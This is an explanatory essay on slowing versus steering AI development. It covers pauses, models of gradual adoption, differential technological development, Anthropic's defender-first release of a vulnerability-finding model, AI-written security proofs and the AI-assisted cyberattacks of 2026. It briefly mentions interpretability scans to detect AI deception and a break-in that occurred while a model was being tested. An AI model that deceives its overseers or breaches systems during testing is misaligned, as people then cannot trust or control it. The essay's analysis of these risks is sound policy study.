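Biologists have shown that a brake on research can be temporary. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Pausing was easier because few laboratories could do such work and most depended on public money. AI companies, by contrast, compete for much larger profits, and their investors want them to continue.

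A badly designed pause could also cause the sudden advance that Bostrom warned of. Suppose that better chips and algorithms double the effective computing power for training every six months. If a one-year pause stops only large training runs, companies can go straight to a model trained with four times as much computing power when the pause ends. They would be no further ahead than without the pause, but nobody would have studied the models in between. Anthropic's delay has a mild form of this problem because its smaller research projects are continuing. UA.News reports that Amodei expects them to make up for part of the lost time.

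A release rule could spread the jump out. If the rule allowed at most three doublings a year after the pause, instead of the usual two, companies would take two years to return to the old trend, and people would have intermediate models to test.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make a more general case for gradual release in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024). In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will happen at some unknown time, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The longer people wait without a disaster, the more likely the technology is safe.

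A simplified example shows why industries should adopt it at different times. Suppose there is an even chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one causes disaster at a rate of 20 per cent a year. After t years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to

e^(−0.2t) / (1 + e^(−0.2t))

The chance of danger is 27 per cent after five years and 12 per cent after ten. An industry should adopt the technology when the benefit exceeds the harm multiplied by this chance. If the harm would be twice the benefit, the industry can start at once. If the harm would be four times the benefit, it should wait five and a half years, and if ten times, eleven years.

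In the full model, the best adoption path usually starts slowly and speeds up later. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because a disaster would then do more harm. Unregulated companies adopt too early because they do not bear all the damage. A single rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough, since the right delay differs by industry.

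The case for waiting is weaker if people learn about harms only by using the technology. Joshua Gans showed in 2025 that faster adoption can then be better, especially when it can be reversed, because people discover problems sooner. One compromise is to allow limited use. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who knows less than the developers and cannot rely on them to report honestly what they learn. They find that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a strict quota on experiments gives the best worst-case result.

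These models treat the technology as a single thing whose safety people gradually learn about. But AI companies replace their leading AI models every few months, and years without a disaster from weaker ones are limited evidence that a stronger one is safe. Releasing an AI model gradually to customers also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

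## Choosing the direction of technology instead of its speed

A driver who can't stop before hitting a tree may still be able to steer around it. Some writers want to steer technology in the same way. They think the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace, so people should speed up the protective ones and delay the dangerous ones. This would avoid one of the worst problems with brakes on AI, because a company can build a defence without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

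### The same two inventions in either order

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used the term differential technological development for trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence when it arrived and perhaps what arrived before it.

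Suppose one invention lets a small group design a deadly virus, and another stops any new virus before it spreads. One arrives in 2030 and the other in 2040. Each year that the design tool exists without the defence, there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. Over the ten years, the chance of catastrophe is about 18 per cent if the tool comes first and zero if the defence does, even though the inventions and the dates are the same in both cases.

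Changing the pace has less effect than changing the order. If the tool still comes first but everything moves twice as fast, the gap lasts five years and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. At half the pace, the gap lasts 20 years and the chance rises to 33 per cent. However, the example overstates the benefit of building the defence first, because real defences are imperfect and people often can't build one until they understand the attack. For instance, they can't develop a vaccine for a particular virus before it appears, although they can make indoor air cleaner in advance.

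Bostrom's example was superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology. Nanotechnology might let someone build tiny robots that copy themselves and destroy the living world, and he expected such robots to be easier to build than a defence against them. Superintelligence could help people design that defence quickly if it came first, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom therefore wanted superintelligence early, and argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually. Differential development can thus be a reason to hurry the riskiest technology, provided that the superintelligence does what people want.

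### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, developed the idea further in *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed that delaying technology is usually very harmful but thought AI required unusual care. He named his position d/acc, where the "d" stands for "defensive" but can also mean "decentralized" or "differential".

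He asks whether a technology makes it easier for people to protect themselves or easier to attack others, where attacking means acting against their interests in a way they feel they have to resist. He also asks whether people can use the protection without depending on a large central authority. An air filter that removes viruses does well on both counts. A worldwide surveillance system might catch terrorists, but whoever ran it could also use it against the public. Bostrom, by contrast, had listed surveillance among the technologies that seemed worth pursuing vigorously.

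Buterin prefers defence partly because he thinks it supports freedom. In his view, people on an island, which is easy to defend, can safely be open and democratic, while people on a steppe have to conquer or be conquered. This is a loose generalisation, since Britain is an island and it conquered much of the world.

The criteria work best when people can agree afterwards who the attacker was, as they usually can when someone empties a stranger's bank account. They work less well for misinformation, where each side may see itself as the defender. The d/acc label now also covers technologies that are hard to describe as defences against anyone. The programme for a 2024 summit, which ended with the *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024), included longevity and brain technology alongside biological defence and computer security.

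The physicist Michael Nielsen observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's essay is not solely a call to stop, slow down or go faster. Buterin's follow-up, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considers giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

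### The bus that Amodei could not stop

Dario Amodei also moved from steering towards braking. In April 2025, he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thought that the forces driving AI were too powerful to stop, but that people could still choose what order to build things in, what to use them for and how to introduce AI to society.

Amodei most wanted to speed up interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Researchers had found millions of concepts inside one of Anthropic's models and could trace some of its reasoning steps. He hoped that before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, they would be able to scan a model for signs of deception, much as doctors scan a patient with an MRI machine.

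His own dates show why steering might not be enough. He expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035, but thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Powerful AI would then exist for at least three years before the scan did. He proposed restricting chip exports to China to give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. Using the lead this way means slowing down, so the 2025 essay already included a small slowdown. It would be too short to cover the three-year gap, unless Anthropic met its more modest goal of detecting most problems in models by 2027.

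By September 2026 Amodei, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", was calling for a slowdown, though not a full pause. To use his metaphor, he now thinks people can slow the bus, even if they can't stop it. But in 2025 he had called progress "inexorable", a belief that gives a company leader a convenient reason to keep going.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to put defence first with a single AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company withheld the model from the public and gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access. Because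 the same model could be used for attack and defence, Anthropic could only change who used it first.

The model found many software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Using the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

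Repairs were much slower. In a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in such software. Outside experts had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent of those they reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629 that it knew of.

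The known fixes cover 12 per cent of the reported flaws. If the unreviewed findings are as likely to be real as the reviewed ones, the fixes cover less than 2 per cent of all the real flaws the models found. The true share is somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many reports were recent. Companies that owned their code did better, using a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for them. The head start most helped organisations that had their own staff to make repairs.

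The defenders' head start was also short. Anyone can download open models and run them without the maker's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Counted from April, a gap of four to seven months would have given defenders until some time between August and November. The institute warned that open models might not repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump so quickly, so the actual head start may have been longer.

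Others thought there had hardly been one. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses of software flaws that Anthropic had published. But those flaws were already known, and recognising a flaw that someone has located is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

### Proofs that attackers can't outwait

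A head start over attackers loses its value when they catch up, but even with a better model, they can't exploit a flaw that a program doesn't have. In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, code that many programs share. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the standard defences are no longer sufficient and that such proofs used to take experts years.

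The libraries already had tests that run them on random inputs and watch for crashes, but such tests cannot try every input. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements that certain failures could not happen, then wrote proofs of these statements for the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs.

The proofs ran to 180 million lines, too many for any person to check by hand, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Before the project, Kleppmann (2025) had explained in *Prediction* why nobody needs to. If an AI writes nonsense, the checking program rejects it and the AI has to try again, so people need to trust only that small program. They still have to make sure that the statement is the one they wanted to prove.

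The work also exposed flaws that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired some of the flaws and proved the new versions safe.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* notes that each proof covers only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and that the tested programs did one thing at a time on RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors, so they run different compiled code. The project is good evidence that AI can make a lasting kind of defence much cheaper, but it has not yet protected much of the software that attackers target.

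### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to its statement, quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and had broken into some systems and knocked some services offline.

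The tools started out as defensive programs. Companies use ones such as ARTEX to attack their own systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found such tools running on 8,105 machines, though that count doesn't separate attackers from legitimate testers. The NCSC gave no total for the attacks, so it is hard to say how large the rise was.

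The timing of the attacks fits the end of the defenders' head start, but the methods do not. The attackers mostly guessed weak passwords, used leaked ones, or got in through badly configured systems. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that they were not exploiting known flaws that organisations had failed to patch. Neither Project Glasswing nor the October proofs could have prevented these attacks. For example, proving that a login program never crashes does not stop an attacker from guessing a weak password.

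These attacks therefore show that people can put the wrong defence first, not that putting defence first fails. Anthropic's head start went mainly to finding obscure flaws in important software, while cheap AI made it profitable to exploit ordinary carelessness at thousands of organisations.

Bostrom classed developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries got them first. But the same tool can help one side more than the other. Dave Chismon of the NCSC told defenders it was an "inconvenient truth" that they can't let AI agents loose as attackers can, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. An agent that changes a live system might break the business it is meant to protect, which doesn't matter to an attacker. Defenders may regain the advantage over time, because each flaw they remove for good forces attackers to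 find another. This will happen only if defenders repair flaws faster than programmers add them.

### Who chooses

Someone also has to decide which technologies are defensive and who gets them first. In April, Anthropic made those decisions. Its choices were sensible, since a repair to Linux protects everyone who uses Linux, but a private company had decided that Apple could use the model and a small hospital could not. By October it was letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, though it still set the conditions. Unchained quoted Buterin's complaint that too many plans on both sides of the AI debate give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

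This objection is much stronger against delaying dangerous technologies than against speeding up defences. Anyone can write security proofs or design a better air filter without permission, but delaying a technology requires stopping the people who want it. Bostrom accepted this in 2002, arguing that if a country refused to control nanotechnology that could destroy the living world, other countries might have to use force. Differential development therefore still requires delaying a dangerous technology whenever a defence will not be ready in time, with all the difficulties of checking and enforcing the delay.

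### Why steering depends on speed

A vehicle's tightest turn has a radius of

v²/a

where v is the speed and a is the sideways acceleration that the tyres can provide. If a is 7 metres per second every second, the same as for braking in the earlier example, the radius is 32 metres at 15 metres per second and 129 metres at 30. Doubling the speed makes the tightest turn four times as wide.

A driver who is too close to an obstacle to stop can sometimes steer around it. The faster car could not stop within 80 metres, but it could miss the tree, because it would travel 45 metres while the driver reacted and about 23 more while moving two metres sideways. If a wall blocked the whole road, braking would be better, because after the driver reacted, a full stop would take 64 metres and a quarter turn 129. Steering technology is likewise most promising when the danger is narrow and identifiable, such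 as one type of software flaw. People who fear superintelligence see it as more like the wall, because they think more capable AI is dangerous in almost every direction.

Faster progress also shortens the head start that defenders have over attackers. The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If open models always stay one doubling behind, the defenders' head start shrinks from eight months to 4.7, and defenders who patch at the same rate fix about 40 per cent fewer flaws before attackers catch up. Faster AI could make up for this by writing the patches, but in 2026 the delay came mostly from people checking reports and testing repairs. A slower pace would give them more time, so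 people who want to choose the direction of technology also have a reason to want it to slow down.

### Making society harder to break

Another proposal is to leave the speed alone and make society more resilient, meaning better able to keep working during a disaster and recover afterwards. This appeals to people who, like Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, think institutions set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital that keeps paper copies of urgent records and practises working without computers can cope with an AI attack, a faulty update or a flood. This approach doesn't require predicting which disaster will happen or getting rivals to agree.

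Britain has begun to do this. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the government has committed £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defences, and £70 million to a centre to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said organisations had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap". Many of the attacks that autumn support his point, because stronger passwords and properly configured systems would have stopped them, however fast AI was improving.

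But resilience takes time to build, so speed still matters. Cyber Shield is a five-year programme, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. If AI's hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double almost 13 times before the programme ended. Some protections, such as offline backups, would keep their value, but automated defences designed for today's attacks would need constant rebuilding.

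Resilience also depends on enough people and institutions surviving for a society to recover. It works much better against the breakdowns that Virilio and Lanier described, such as a failure of connected computers, than against an engineered pandemic that kills a large share of the people who run hospitals and power stations. It helps against extinction only if it stops the disaster from spreading that far.
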